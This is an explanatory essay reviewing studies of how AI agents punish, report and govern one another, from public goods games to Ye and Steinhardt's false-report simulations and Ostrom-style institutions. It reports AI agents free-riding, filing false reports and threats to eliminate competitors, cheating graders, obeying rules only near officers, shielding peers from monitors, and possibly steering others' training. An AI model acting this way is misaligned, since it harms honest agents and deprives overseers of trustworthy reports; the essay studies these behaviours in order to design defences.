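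So it mattered a great deal whether agents were rewarded for punishing, but the rewards came from the simulation, which always had a correct record of who had defected. In practice, a governing system that rewarded only justified punishment would have to find out who had cheated, and could then impose the penalty itself. Rewarding agents could still save the system work, since it would only have to check the cases they reported.

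Agents punished cooperators here too, although they lost 10 points by doing so and gained nothing. With direct punishment, they did this so often during roughly the first 140 episodes (of ten rounds each) that it discouraged cooperation. Defectors were plentiful, so agents then learned that they gained points by punishing them, and cooperation rose sharply at around episode 350. After that, agents almost never punished a cooperator.

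Groups with third-party punishment cooperated sooner and ended up cooperating more, but they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi suspect that cooperation spread too quickly for the agents to meet enough defectors to learn whom to punish. As in the result about silly rules, agents seem to need practice on real violations.

Groups that used both kinds of punishment cooperated most but earned the least, because every game gave agents two chances to punish. Groups that used only direct punishment cooperated slightly less and earned the most. Enforcement can therefore lose agents more than it gains them, even when they cooperate at a high rate.

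Reputation helped agents pick cooperative partners, but when they could also see a target's reputation while deciding whether to punish, groups drifted back into defection. Punishment worked better when agents judged only the target's latest act. The small networks may have had too much to learn at once, but the result is a reason for caution about graduated sanctions, which depend on an agent's record.

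### Language models choose whether to live with sanctions

A language model's training data covers fairness, punishment and probably the public goods game itself, so the model doesn't need thousands of rounds to learn what a fine is. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested whether such models would choose to have sanctions and then use them.

They adapted a 2006 experiment with human participants. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds with a multiplier of 1.6. In each round, every agent first joined either a group with sanctions or one without, then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute to that group's pot. Members of the group with sanctions could then spend up to 20 more tokens punishing or rewarding one another. Each token spent on punishment took 3 from the recipient, and each token spent on reward gave the recipient 1.

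Agents saw what everyone had done, but the software shuffled the names every round, so an agent couldn't check whether a player it had punished had improved. Agents also couldn't talk to each other. The prompts described the game without telling agents to cooperate or to maximise anything.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 or less |
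|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (2006) | 18.3 | 92.9% by the end | 1.66 | close to 0% by the end |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort (one run) | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
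| o1-preview (one run) | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

The last five rows show reasoning models, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. They contributed less than the other four models. o1-mini free-rode most of the time and wrote in its reasoning that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. Its groups gradually stopped using sanctions, and their contributions fell to zero. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily make models cooperate, and may lead them to choices that are individually rational but bad for the group.

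The evidence that reasoning itself causes free-riding is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The two sets of models differ in many other ways, including how their developers trained them. The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the test of o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort. Its average contribution rose with effort. At high effort it also free-rode more often, but that result comes from a single run. At medium effort it chose sanctions every time and never free-rode. At low and medium effort it mostly contributed the same moderate amount whatever the others did, which looks more like a fixed habit than a calculation.

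These models also predate March 2025, and much stronger reasoning models have replaced them. In Ozer's 2026 coding teams, some recent models never cheated and others nearly always did, so "reasoning model" is probably too broad a category to predict how an agent will behave.

People in the original experiment mostly punished, while every model preferred rewards. GPT-4o didn't punish at all. This may be partly because its groups had no outright free riders, but many of its agents contributed only moderate amounts, and no agent punished them for it. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence.

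Rewards are a more expensive way to enforce a rule than punishment. In the four-player example, it takes more than 12 reward tokens to make contributing more attractive than free-riding, compared with five punishment tokens. The group must also keep paying rewards for as long as it wants cooperation, whereas it spends nothing on punishment when the threat alone deters free-riding.

The experiment can't show that the power to punish caused agents to cooperate, because they chose their own groups. A model that tends to contribute may also tend to choose a group with rules. GPT-4o-mini contributed more than GPT-4o even though it chose sanctions much less often. To measure the effect of the power itself, researchers would have to assign agents to the two groups at random.

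Sanctions can even leave a group worse off. If no agent had contributed, rewarded or punished, each would have ended a round with 40 tokens, counting the 20 it could have spent on sanctions. In its one run, o3-mini at high effort averaged about 37.

### When the enforcers leave

A fine is much more useful if agents keep to the rule after the threat is gone. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's groups with direct punishment but no choice of partners, compliance depended somewhat on continued enforcement. As cooperation spread, agents had fewer defectors to punish, so they punished less. Some agents then began to defect again, punishment increased, and the cycle repeated on a small scale.

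In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that use a system, also called PAVE, to decide when to break a rule. Ten agents in a simulated town follow traffic rules. Before breaking a rule, an agent scores how legitimate the violation would be, considering whether it is necessary, proportionate and the only option. The agent can break the rule only if the score reaches a threshold that depends on its personality.

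In the first scenario, a café catches fire and the only way out leads through a red light. With GPT-4o, agents broke the rule at 81% of the opportunities. The second scenario added traffic officers at two intersections, and agents obeyed 94% of the officers' instructions to hold back. The map is a grid of tiles, and agents broke the rules in 5% of cases within three tiles of an officer but in 65% of cases more than twelve tiles away. The officers did not change how agents behaved at the café exit, where no officer was posted.

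The effect of distance is less informative than it looks because the agents were, to some extent, following instructions. The researchers had prompted them to treat detection as less likely the farther away an officer was.

The next morning, with no fire and no officers, agents broke the rules 4% to 9% of the time, compared with 3% to 8% on the morning after a fire without officers. Yehia and colleagues conclude that the effect of authority does not persist, although earlier in the paper they describe a deterrent that lingers after enforcement ends.

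The experiment can't show whether the officers had a lasting deterrent effect. With no fire, agents had hardly any reason to run a red light, so even a strong lasting effect couldn't have lowered the figures much. A proper test would be to start a second fire without officers and compare agents that met officers during the first fire with agents that didn't.

An officer had more room to make a difference in another scenario, where the researchers scripted jaywalkers to tempt agents that were late for a meeting. Simpler agents without the legitimacy check followed the jaywalkers 58% of the time when there was no officer, and 42% of the time the next day, when an officer stood by silently. Running the days in the opposite order would show whether the agents still hold back after the officer leaves.

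The officers also only gave instructions or stood nearby and didn't fine anyone, so the study provides little evidence about how long an agent would remember a penalty. An agent that still has the notice of a fine in its context might stay honest, much as Cahyono's pairs kept colluding after the reward had stopped, but none of these studies tested that.

### From trained players to language models

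The trained players learned slowly from penalties: Dasgupta and Musolesi's groups with direct punishment needed about 3,500 rounds before cooperation rose sharply, whereas DeepMind's whole conference lasted 85 minutes. A language-model agent can react to the first penalty it reads about, as Okamoto's purchasing agents did after learning that a peer had been fined. So the long early phase in which trained agents punish at random doesn't apply to agents with frozen weights.

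The finding that agents punish only when they gain from it doesn't seem to hold fully for language-model agents either. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025) describes language-model agents that saw one player treat another selfishly and could pay to punish the selfish player. Of these agents, 64.8% punished when others could see their decision, and 48.9% did when nobody could. Trained agents that lost by punishing, by contrast, learned not to do it at all. However, the researchers had built the language-model agents to imitate people in a psychology experiment, and an agent doing a company's accounts may be less willing to spend its budget on punishing others.

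Reputation was a weak incentive for punishers in both kinds of system. Dasgupta and Musolesi's trained agents did not generally prefer partners that punished, although groups with direct punishment favoured those that punished fairly. The language-model agents trusted a partner equally whether or not it had punished a selfish player, unless the prompt told them to consider its past behaviour. A developer can fix this by adding a sentence to the prompt, which is much easier than retraining a network.

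Punishment of cooperators may carry over for different reasons. Trained agents did it because they were exploring, because they hadn't seen enough violations, or because it paid. There is little evidence on language models. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion weights aimed its punishments at low contributors, but the results for different sizes don't show whether larger models generally aim better. The models hardly retaliated. The correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next was between −0.13 and +0.12. If this holds more widely, an agent that punishes a cheat is unlikely to be punished in return, at least in a game where agents don't talk.

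These games also remove the difficulty most likely to lead a language model to punish an innocent agent, which is working out who cheated. The software shows exactly what each player contributed, so nobody has to investigate or weigh a denial. In AI Digest's game, agents had to judge guilt from what others said, and they voted against an innocent agent. An agent may also accuse an honest rival on purpose, but it has little chance to do so when contributions are public.

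Groups of language models can probably settle on bad norms at least as easily as the berry planters did. Yehia and colleagues cite Ashery and colleagues (2025), who found that populations of language models develop shared conventions and that a small, determined minority can overturn them. In Ozer's teams, one teammate's remark led several agents to call cheating the norm, whereas the berry planters needed many zaps to learn that blue was acceptable.

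## Can rule-breakers turn a reporting system against honest agents?

The agents in DeepMind's swarm had nothing to gain by lying in a complaint, because nobody acted on complaints. But if a report can get a rival removed and guilt is open to dispute, agents can compete by filing false reports. Ye and Steinhardt studied what language-model agents do in this situation and how a platform can limit the harm.

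### A social network, a chatbot contest and a lake

Ye and Steinhardt built three simulations, each lasting up to fifteen rounds. In all three, agents could message each other privately and report one another, giving a reason. The researchers told every agent that it was responsible for reporting violations and warned that a report could get its target banned. Agents saw a list of banned agents but not who had reported them.

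In the marketing simulation, 16 to 64 agents advertise products to 64 simulated users, who each vote for one post per round or abstain. The rules, adapted from Meta's advertising policies, include bans on deceptive claims and body-shaming ads.

In the chatbot simulation, the software pairs the agents at random in each round and gives both agents in a pair the same user request. Five simulated users choose the better answer, and the winner gets a point. The rules come from OpenAI's usage policies and forbid harmful content, deception and misuse of private data.

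In the third simulation, 4 to 20 agents fish in a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each agent can catch up to 100 fish per round, and its catch is its reward. The P fish that remain then breed, adding 0.3 × P × (1 − P/3,000) new ones. If twenty agents each catch 100, 1,000 fish remain and 200 are added, so the same catch in the next round would empty the lake. The lake can replace at most 225 fish per round, or about 11 per agent when there are twenty. The rules, based on a United Nations code for fisheries, require sustainable fishing and honest reporting of catches.

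### How the researchers made bad agents

Half the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made the bad agents in two ways.

The first was extra training. They trained Qwen3-Next-80B, an openly available model, on 20,000 examples of bad advice and insecure code. None of the examples involved advertising, fishing or reporting, but earlier research had found that narrow training like this can make a model misbehave in unrelated tasks, an effect called emergent misalignment. The good agents were copies of the same model trained on good advice and secure code, so extra training alone could not explain any difference between the groups.

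The second way was to give agents aggressive instructions. One version told an agent to win at all costs and ignore ethics, but did not mention reports. A second hinted that the enforcement system could help it get rid of competitors, and a third told it outright to report competitors and make up justifications. The good agents in these runs had instructions to be friendly, follow the rules and report violations.

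The agents with extra training are the more interesting case because nobody told them to misuse reports. An agent that files false reports when instructed to shows only that it follows instructions.

### When any report removes its target

Ye and Steinhardt began with the rule that any report removes the agent it names. They then had GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, read the agents' output and decide which agents had broken the rules. They counted a report as false if GPT-5-mini had not found a violation by the reported agent.

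The trained bad agents broke the rules much more often than the good ones in all three simulations. They also misused the reporting system in two of them, marketing and the chatbot contest, where their reports were false much more often than the good agents' reports. When Ye and Steinhardt repeated the experiment with another model, GPT-OSS-120B, the bad agents filed more false reports than accurate ones in those two simulations. In the fishing simulation, the bad agents' reports were mostly accurate with both models.

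Some bad agents wrote down why they made false reports. One reported an agent whose post about a speaker "might be taking away potential customers from my product". Another wrote that "it's always good to eliminate competition". None of the good agents gave reasons like these. A few bad agents also asked others to report a third agent, or threatened competitors.

The simple rule treated all reports alike, so it removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones in marketing and the chatbot contest. If the good agents file four accurate reports in a round and the bad agents file four false ones, each against a different agent, both sides lose four members. The honest agents that have been removed can no longer report anyone, so the system also loses the accurate reports they would have filed.

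After training on only 1,000 examples, neither group in the marketing simulation filed any reports. As training increased from 10,000 to 20,000 examples, both the good agents' accurate reports and the bad agents' false reports increased.

The chatbot result is weaker evidence that agents discovered this strategy by themselves. In early trials, the chatbot agents rarely thought about reporting, so Ye and Steinhardt added a note telling every agent to think about how to improve its leaderboard position and whether its last opponent had done anything it should report. The note doesn't recommend false reports, but it may have suggested the idea by mentioning winning and reporting together. The good agents received the same note and reported much less dishonestly, so the note can't be the whole explanation.

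### Why the bad fishers mostly told the truth

Ye and Steinhardt think the trained agents lied when lying served their interests. Marketing agents compete for the same 64 votes, so 16 agents get at most four each on average. Removing any one of them raises that limit to about 4.3, whether or not the removed agent had broken a rule. On the lake, agents that catch too many fish threaten everyone's future catch. A selfish agent therefore gains most by reporting those agents, which have usually broken the rule on sustainable fishing.

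This explains why the bad fishers reported heavy catchers, but not why they didn't report the others. Removing a moderate fisher also leaves more fish for everyone else, and reporting had no downside, so a purely calculating agent would have reported everybody. The explanation fits the chatbot contest less well, because an agent there plays about one match per round no matter how many competitors remain, so it improves its chances only by removing opponents that are stronger than average.

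The agents may also have reported more accurately on the lake because they had better evidence. Every agent there sees how much the others caught. A marketing agent sees only the most popular posts, and it can't tell from a post whether the advertised battery really lasts forty hours. Ye and Steinhardt varied the number of posts that agents saw from 4 to 16 and found no clear effect on false reports. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because seeing more posts wouldn't have helped an agent check the claims in them.

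The rate of false reports also stayed about the same when the number of marketing agents rose from 16 to 64, even though removing one agent raises the others' average votes by about 7% in a group of 16 and by less than 2% in a group of 64. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that any gain may be enough when reporting has no downside, or that the models may not have been sophisticated enough to adjust, but they don't choose between these explanations.

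The good result for fishing also disappeared when the bad agents had aggressive instructions. Even those told only to win at all costs filed false reports far more often than the trained agents did, and the simulation collapsed within three rounds because so many agents had been removed.

### Four alternatives to the simple rule

Ye and Steinhardt call the simple rule Naive and compare it with four others.

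Under Checked, an AI judge examines every report before the platform acts on it. The judge is Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, because running a large one would cost too much on a busy platform. The judge reads the rules, the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reason given for the report. The platform removes the accused agent only if the judge finds a clear violation.

A false reporter loses nothing under Checked and can try again in the next round. If the judge convicts an innocent agent 10% of the time and its errors are independent, an attacker who reports the same innocent agent in each of fifteen rounds has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁵) of getting at least one conviction.

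Backfire deals with false reports by removing the reporter whenever the judge rejects its report. This stops persistent liars, but it also punishes honest agents for a single mistake. It could even remove a whistleblower for a correct report that the judge failed to understand.

RepVote keeps a reliability score for each agent. If the judge has upheld v of an agent's reports and rejected f of them, its score is

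R = (2 + v)/(3 + v + F), where F = f.

Every agent therefore starts with a score of 2/3, as if it had already made two correct reports and one false one. When an agent reports another, the platform adds the reporter's score to the suspicion against the target. Once the suspicion reaches 2/3, the judge examines the case. The platform then updates the scores of all the agents that contributed and resets the suspicion to zero. A new agent can trigger a check by itself, but an agent with a score of 1/3 needs at least one other agent to report the same target.

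An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing accurate reports with false ones. Ye and Steinhardt call this reputation laundering. EscRepVote makes it harder by increasing the penalty with each false report. The first adds 3 to F, the second adds 6 and the third adds 9, so that

F = 3 × f(f + 1)/2.

This is a form of graduated sanction, except that the agent loses credibility rather than points. The increase matters because a fixed penalty lets a dishonest agent's score level off. If every false report added 3 to F, the score of an agent that lied half the time would settle at about 0.25. With growing penalties, its score keeps falling towards zero.

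### One honest mistake and a series of lies

Suppose an honest agent makes four correct reports and then makes a mistake. Another agent files false reports from the start, and a third hides four false reports among eight correct ones. The table shows their scores, assuming the judge examined every report and decided correctly.

| Agent's record | RepVote score | EscRepVote score |
|---|---|---|
| New agent, no reports | 0.67 | 0.67 |
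| Honest agent, 4 correct | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| The same agent after 1 mistake | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| The same agent after 2 more correct reports | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| False reporter, 1 false | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| False reporter, 3 false | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Launderer, 8 correct and 4 false | 0.67 | 0.24 |

Under EscRepVote, the honest agent briefly falls below the 2/3 threshold and recovers after two more correct reports. The launderer can still trigger a check by itself under RepVote, but not under EscRepVote.

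If an honest newcomer's first report is wrong, its score falls to 0.33, the same as a deliberate liar's. It then needs six correct reports to return to 2/3, and the judge will probably look at them only if other agents report the same targets, so the newcomer may never recover in a fifteen-round simulation.

An attacker could build up a good record and then use it to make false reports. If it made 30 reports, 10 could be false under RepVote without its score ever falling below 2/3, but only 2 could be false under EscRepVote. If it made 300, the limits would be 100 under RepVote and 9 under EscRepVote.

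These limits apply to an agent acting alone, and Ye and Steinhardt don't claim that their analysis covers coordinated attacks. Two liars with scores of 1/3 could still trigger a check together. If the judge rejected both reports, their scores would each drop to 1/6, and four agents with that score would be needed to trigger another check.

Even a high score only gets a report examined, so the attacker still has to fool the judge or hope for an error. A low score harms a liar very little, because EscRepVote never removes agents for false reports and a liar with no credibility can go on selling its product. But an honest agent with the same score can no longer get a real violation checked by reporting it alone.

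### How much the alternatives helped

Ye and Steinhardt measured how well each system separated rule-breakers from compliant agents. In each round, they plotted the share of rule-breakers removed so far against the share of compliant agents removed. They then divided the area under the curve by the area that random removal would give. A score of 1 is no better than chance, and a score of 3 roughly means that the system removed rule-breakers at three times the rate of compliant agents. The table gives averages over eight runs.

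| Simulation and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing, trained | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Marketing, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Marketing, hint to misuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Marketing, told to misuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbot, trained | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
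| Chatbot, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbot, hint to misuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbot, told to misuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishing, trained | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishing, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishing, hint to misuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishing, told to misuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

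The simple rule did worse than chance in five of the twelve cases. EscRepVote beat the simple rule in all twelve and never scored below 1.77. Ye and Steinhardt report that their best system wrongly removed about half as many compliant agents as the simple rule did, while removing the same share of rule-breakers.

No system was best in every case. Backfire came first in five cases, all with bad agents that had been encouraged to misuse reports. Those agents filed many false reports, which gave Backfire many chances to remove them. But with trained agents in the chatbot contest, Backfire scored 0.72, the worst result in the table. EscRepVote came first in only four cases but was in the top two in eleven. Ye and Steinhardt therefore recommend it to operators that don't know what kind of bad agents to expect.

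Small differences in the table may be due to chance. In a separate test with four runs instead of eight, EscRepVote with the same settings scored 3.40 for trained marketing agents, against 2.76 in the table. For chatbots told to win, it scored 3.13, against 3.93 in the table. The advantage over the simple rule is more reliable because it appears in every case.

The scores may also understate how well Backfire works. An agent counts as compliant if GPT-5-mini never finds that it broke one of the nine marketing rules, and those rules don't mention false reports. An agent that posts honest ads but files false reports about its competitors could count as compliant, and removing it would lower Backfire's score. The scores also cover only which agents were removed, so they don't show whether the remaining agents behaved better.

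Filtering reports by reliability was also meant to reduce use of the judge. EscRepVote used the judge less than Checked did in eight of the twelve cases, with differences ranging from 37% less to 71% more.

### The judge can be wrong too

All four alternatives, and the evidence that they work, rely on an AI judge. Ye and Steinhardt checked GPT-5-mini's verdicts against those of GPT-5.4, a more expensive model, using more detailed criteria. The verdicts matched for 89% of agents in marketing, 81% in the chatbot contest and 82% in fishing.

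In most of the disagreements, GPT-5-mini had missed a violation. GPT-5.4 found violations by 13% of the agents that GPT-5-mini had cleared in marketing, 28% in the chatbot contest and 37% in fishing. So some of the reports that Ye and Steinhardt counted as false were probably accurate. This is unlikely to explain why bad agents made more false reports than good ones, since good agents' reports went through the same check. The missed violations also suggest that reports in fishing were even more accurate than the figures indicate.

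The judge that decides on removals is much smaller than GPT-5-mini and has less information. GPT-5-mini could read the agents' written reasoning, but this judge sees only their actions, as a real platform probably would. Its instructions also leave out the product description, so it has little chance of telling whether an advertised feature exists. The accused agent can't reply, while the reporter's reason is included in the text the judge reads. An attacker could write that reason to mislead the judge, and Ye and Steinhardt acknowledge that they didn't test attacks on the judge.

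Even a fairly good judge can remove more innocent agents than guilty ones if most reports are false. Suppose it convicts 80% of the guilty agents it examines and 10% of the innocent ones. If half of 200 reports are accurate, it removes 80 guilty agents and 10 innocent ones. If only 20 are accurate, it removes 16 guilty agents and 18 innocent ones. So it helps to filter out reports from known liars before the judge sees them, as the reliability scores try to do.

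### Agents that voted to "kill" a peer

A platform could let agents vote on an accusation instead of relying on one judge. This protects an innocent agent only if the voters check the evidence themselves, and a company's simulation gives some reason to doubt that they will.

Emergence AI, a start-up that helps small businesses build AI applications, describes its simulated town in *EMERGENCE WORLD*. The agents there have lasting memories and can use the internet and live news. In the first version, ten agents lived in each of five parallel towns. According to SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation*, the agents in the town run by Anthropic's Claude cast 332 votes on 58 proposals and agreed 98% of the time. The researchers called this "rubber-stamp" conformity. Voting is a weak check if agents approve nearly everything, though these proposals may have been uncontroversial.

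*AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026) reports on the second version, which Emergence released in September 2026. It had seven identical worlds, each run by different models, and lasted 16 days. The researchers introduced unexpected events, including phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. In one scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent.

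Barkley doesn't say that a false accusation led to the vote. Nor does Barkley describe the false information, or say whether the condemned agent had broken a rule or how often such votes occurred. The article includes no comparison with a world where the agents had accurate information. The account comes from a company that sells AI products, and Barkley writes only that the results "purport to show" how agents respond to such events.

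Still, voting would be less useful if agents didn't check the information they were given. If nine agents each judge a case correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all nine repeat what one equally accurate agent told them, their verdict is right only 70% of the time. The vote would also be unanimous, which could make a wrong verdict look especially convincing.

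### Could agents use sanctions to change how other agents are trained?

In Ye and Steinhardt's simulations, a false report makes its target lose future rewards but doesn't change any model's weights. If developers used those rewards to train the agents, the effects could last much longer. In a November 2026 post, *Social Sanction Gaming gives Multi-Agent AIs Powerful Control over their Reinforcement*, Khoriaty and Riché describe how agents might exploit this.

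When agents work together, one agent can affect whether another succeeds by sharing an answer, withholding help or sabotaging its work. An agent that helps only the peers whose behaviour it likes could influence what training rewards. Khoriaty and Riché call this social sanction gaming and treat it as a form of credit hacking, a term that *Gradient hacking* uses for several hypothetical ways a model could manipulate its own training.

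Suppose half the agents in a training run report faulty tests and the other half quietly cheat. Both groups normally succeed half the time. An influential agent prefers the cheats, so it helps them, raising their success rate to 70%, and obstructs the others, lowering theirs to 30%. If each round of training scales each group's share in proportion to its success rate, the cheats' share rises from 50% to 70% after one round, 84% after two and 93% after three. Actual training usually moves in smaller steps, but the direction would be the same.

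False reports could have a similar effect. If a system removed agents as soon as someone reported them, and a developer trained a model on the resulting rewards, the model would learn to avoid whatever the reported agents had been doing. If most of those agents were honest, the model could learn to be less honest.

Khoriaty and Riché argue that training may not discourage an agent from spending its effort this way, because the agent may lose little of its own reward, although this depends on how the developer sets the rewards. In the marketing simulation, for example, an agent would lose votes by helping a competitor but might gain some by obstructing one.

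Khoriaty and Riché describe their post as "conceptual and speculative". To shape future models this way, an agent would have to prefer certain behaviour, recognise it in its peers and have enough influence over their success. OpenAI's agents helped one another during the Hugging Face attack, but the motives they recorded mostly concerned the grader and solutions, not shaping future models. Agents with different preferences might also cancel out each other's influence. That is less likely when all the agents are copies of one model, as in DeepMind's swarm, because they may well favour the same behaviour.

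## What rules and institutions would make agents' reports count?

Nobody acted on the reports in DeepMind's swarm, while Ye and Steinhardt's simplest platform acted on every report, including the false ones. For an approach between these extremes, Paglieri and his colleagues draw on the work of the political scientist Elinor Ostrom. She studied commons, which are shared resources that are hard to fence off, such as pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. According to The Next Web, the DeepMind paper treats the swarm's shared library as a commons too.

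### How villages kept their pastures

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom compared communities that had looked after a shared resource for generations with others that had failed. Many economists had expected people to ruin a commons unless the state or a private owner took charge of it. The successful communities had very different rules, but she found eight features that most of them shared and called them design principles.

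Four of these matter most for enforcement. The first is monitoring by people who use the resource or answer to those who do. In the Swiss village of Törbel, the official who fined farmers for grazing too many cows kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations. The second is graduated sanctions, meaning penalties that rise with repeated or more serious violations. The third is a quick and cheap way to settle disputes, like the farmers' water court in Valencia, which meets every Thursday. The fourth is that most people who live under the rules can help change them.

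The remaining principles are clear limits on who may use the resource, rules that suit local conditions, outside authorities that let users organise themselves, and several layers of organisation for large systems.

Ostrom thought a small first penalty could work because most people will follow a rule as long as they believe others do too. The penalty shows the offender that somebody noticed and reassures everybody else. The converts in DeepMind's swarm fit this account fairly well, since prover-mu refrained from cheating until it saw other agents cheat without consequences.

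Her evidence comes from human communities in which many members had known one another all their lives. It shows what lasting institutions had in common, but not that a new group will succeed by copying them.

### The library as a commons

Unlike grass in a shared pasture, a proof in a library isn't used up when agents read it. But the agents could use up the pool of unsolved problems. Each fake proof removed a problem from that pool and made the library less reliable. Rules for such a library therefore have to control what agents add rather than how much they read.

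Every agent could inspect the library, but none earned anything by doing so. Törbel's solution would be to reward agents for finding fakes, with a deposit to discourage baseless disputes. Suppose an agent puts down 0.25 points to dispute a proof. If the referee agrees, the agent gets its deposit back plus 0.5 points; otherwise it loses the deposit. An agent then gains on average if it has more than a one-in-three chance of winning the dispute. An auditor that is 95% sure gains about 0.46 points on average, while a liar that fools the referee one time in ten loses about 0.18. A liar might still accept that loss if the dispute delays a rival, so the organisers would probably also need something like Ye and Steinhardt's reliability scores.

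Payment may not be enough if agents are reluctant to report one another. Axios' *When AI agents help each other instead of following orders* (2026) describes work led by Dawn Song, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley. She warns that an AI monitor might protect its peers by not flagging their failures. Some critics think the experiment's design explains much of the result.

If the organisers of this swarm had used graduated sanctions, they would still have had to cancel the credit and reopen the problem after every fake, and be lenient only about the extra penalty. With a warning for the first fake, a fine for the second and a ban for the third, the 14 cheats could have submitted 42 fakes before the last of them was banned, and only 34 problems were left.

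Agents could be useful in writing the rules, because they found the gap in the grader before the organisers did and several suggested good repairs. But two of the agents that suggested repairs had also cheated, and an agent can propose a rule that favours its own way of cheating. A cautious approach would let any agent propose a change but leave the decision to the organisers.

### Official channels, votes and cutting off computing power

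Paglieri and his colleagues want developers to adopt graduated sanctions and "collective-choice rules", which are rules for making joint decisions. Their proposals include temporary bans and votes on disputes. They also want official communication channels that are "attractive, structured, auditable, and monitored", as quoted in The Indian Express. Attractiveness matters because OpenAI's agents built their own channels, and agents might still use an improvised board if the official one is slow or full of irrelevant messages.

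The researchers, quoted by Clark, believe that groups of current models "already harbor the foundations of self-governance" but need institutions to support it. Their evidence comes from swarms that had no such institutions, so it gives a reason to test whether institutions would help but doesn't yet show that they would.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond of the Cooperative AI Foundation and others, suggests that agents could cut off a rule-breaker's computing power. This would stop an agent that ignores fines. But the paper warns that coalitions might gang up on innocent agents.

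In DeepMind's swarm, the result of a vote to cut off an agent would have depended heavily on the number of votes required. If ten votes were enough, the 14 cheats could have removed every whistleblower. If it took a majority of all 100 agents, the 24 whistleblowers would have fallen far short, because 62 agents didn't know anything was wrong. A threshold of 15 to 24 votes would have favoured the whistleblowers, but only because they happened to outnumber the cheats, which nobody could have known in advance.

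Votes seem better suited to setting rules than to deciding who broke them. Agents can reasonably disagree about whether accepted proofs should wait ten minutes before entering the library, but whether a proof redefines a symbol is a matter of fact that a referee can settle.

### A market with published penalties

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, tested escalating penalties on language-model agents in a simulated market. Two agents run competing firms that can each make two goods. Each round, they decide how much of each good to produce, and a good's price falls as the total amount produced rises. The agents can't talk to each other, but they see past prices, quantities and profits, and keep written plans and insights from round to round.

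The market comes from a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which language-model firms learned to divide the goods between them. The price of each good was 100 − Q/2, where Q is the total amount of that good produced. Suppose each firm can make one good for 40 per unit and the other for 50, and each firm's cheaper good is the other's more expensive one. If each firm does the best it can against the other, it makes about 47 units of its cheaper good and 27 of the other. The price of each good is then about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 per round. If they instead divide the market and each makes only 60 units of its cheaper good, the price rises to 70 and each earns 1,800 per round, about 356 more.

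Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared three conditions. In the first, the agents had no rules against dividing the market. In the second, their prompts banned it, but nobody enforced the ban. In the third, a governing system enforced a public list of rules, using a program with fixed thresholds instead of a language model. The program checked for firms that changed their output in step, became unusually similar in output, dominated one good or specialised too heavily.

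The rules follow a grammar that Ostrom published with Sue Crawford in 1995. Each rule states whom it covers, what they must, may or must not do, under what conditions, and what happens if they break it. DeepMind's warning to its agents had all these parts, including "zero credit" as the consequence, but there was nobody to impose it when the grader missed a fake.

In the market, a first violation led to a public warning without a fine. Further violations brought fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of 200. Even the 35% fine would take 630 from a firm earning 1,800, more than the firm gains by dividing the market. As a last resort, the system suspended a firm for a period such as five rounds. Warnings and suspensions expired, and a fined firm could earn credits towards a lower fine if the market stayed more competitive for two rounds.

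The table gives the results of 90 runs per condition. The score runs from 0 (no sign of market division) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban only | Enforced penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with strong or severe division | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs with severe division | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The enforced penalties lowered the average score for all six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The written ban had little effect overall, and two GPT-5 Mini firms divided the market more with the ban than without it.

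Written instructions don't always fail. *How to control an agent swarm* (Krishnan, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that adding ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack computer systems outside their task. The comparison changed both the software and the prompt, so it doesn't show how much the prompt contributed.

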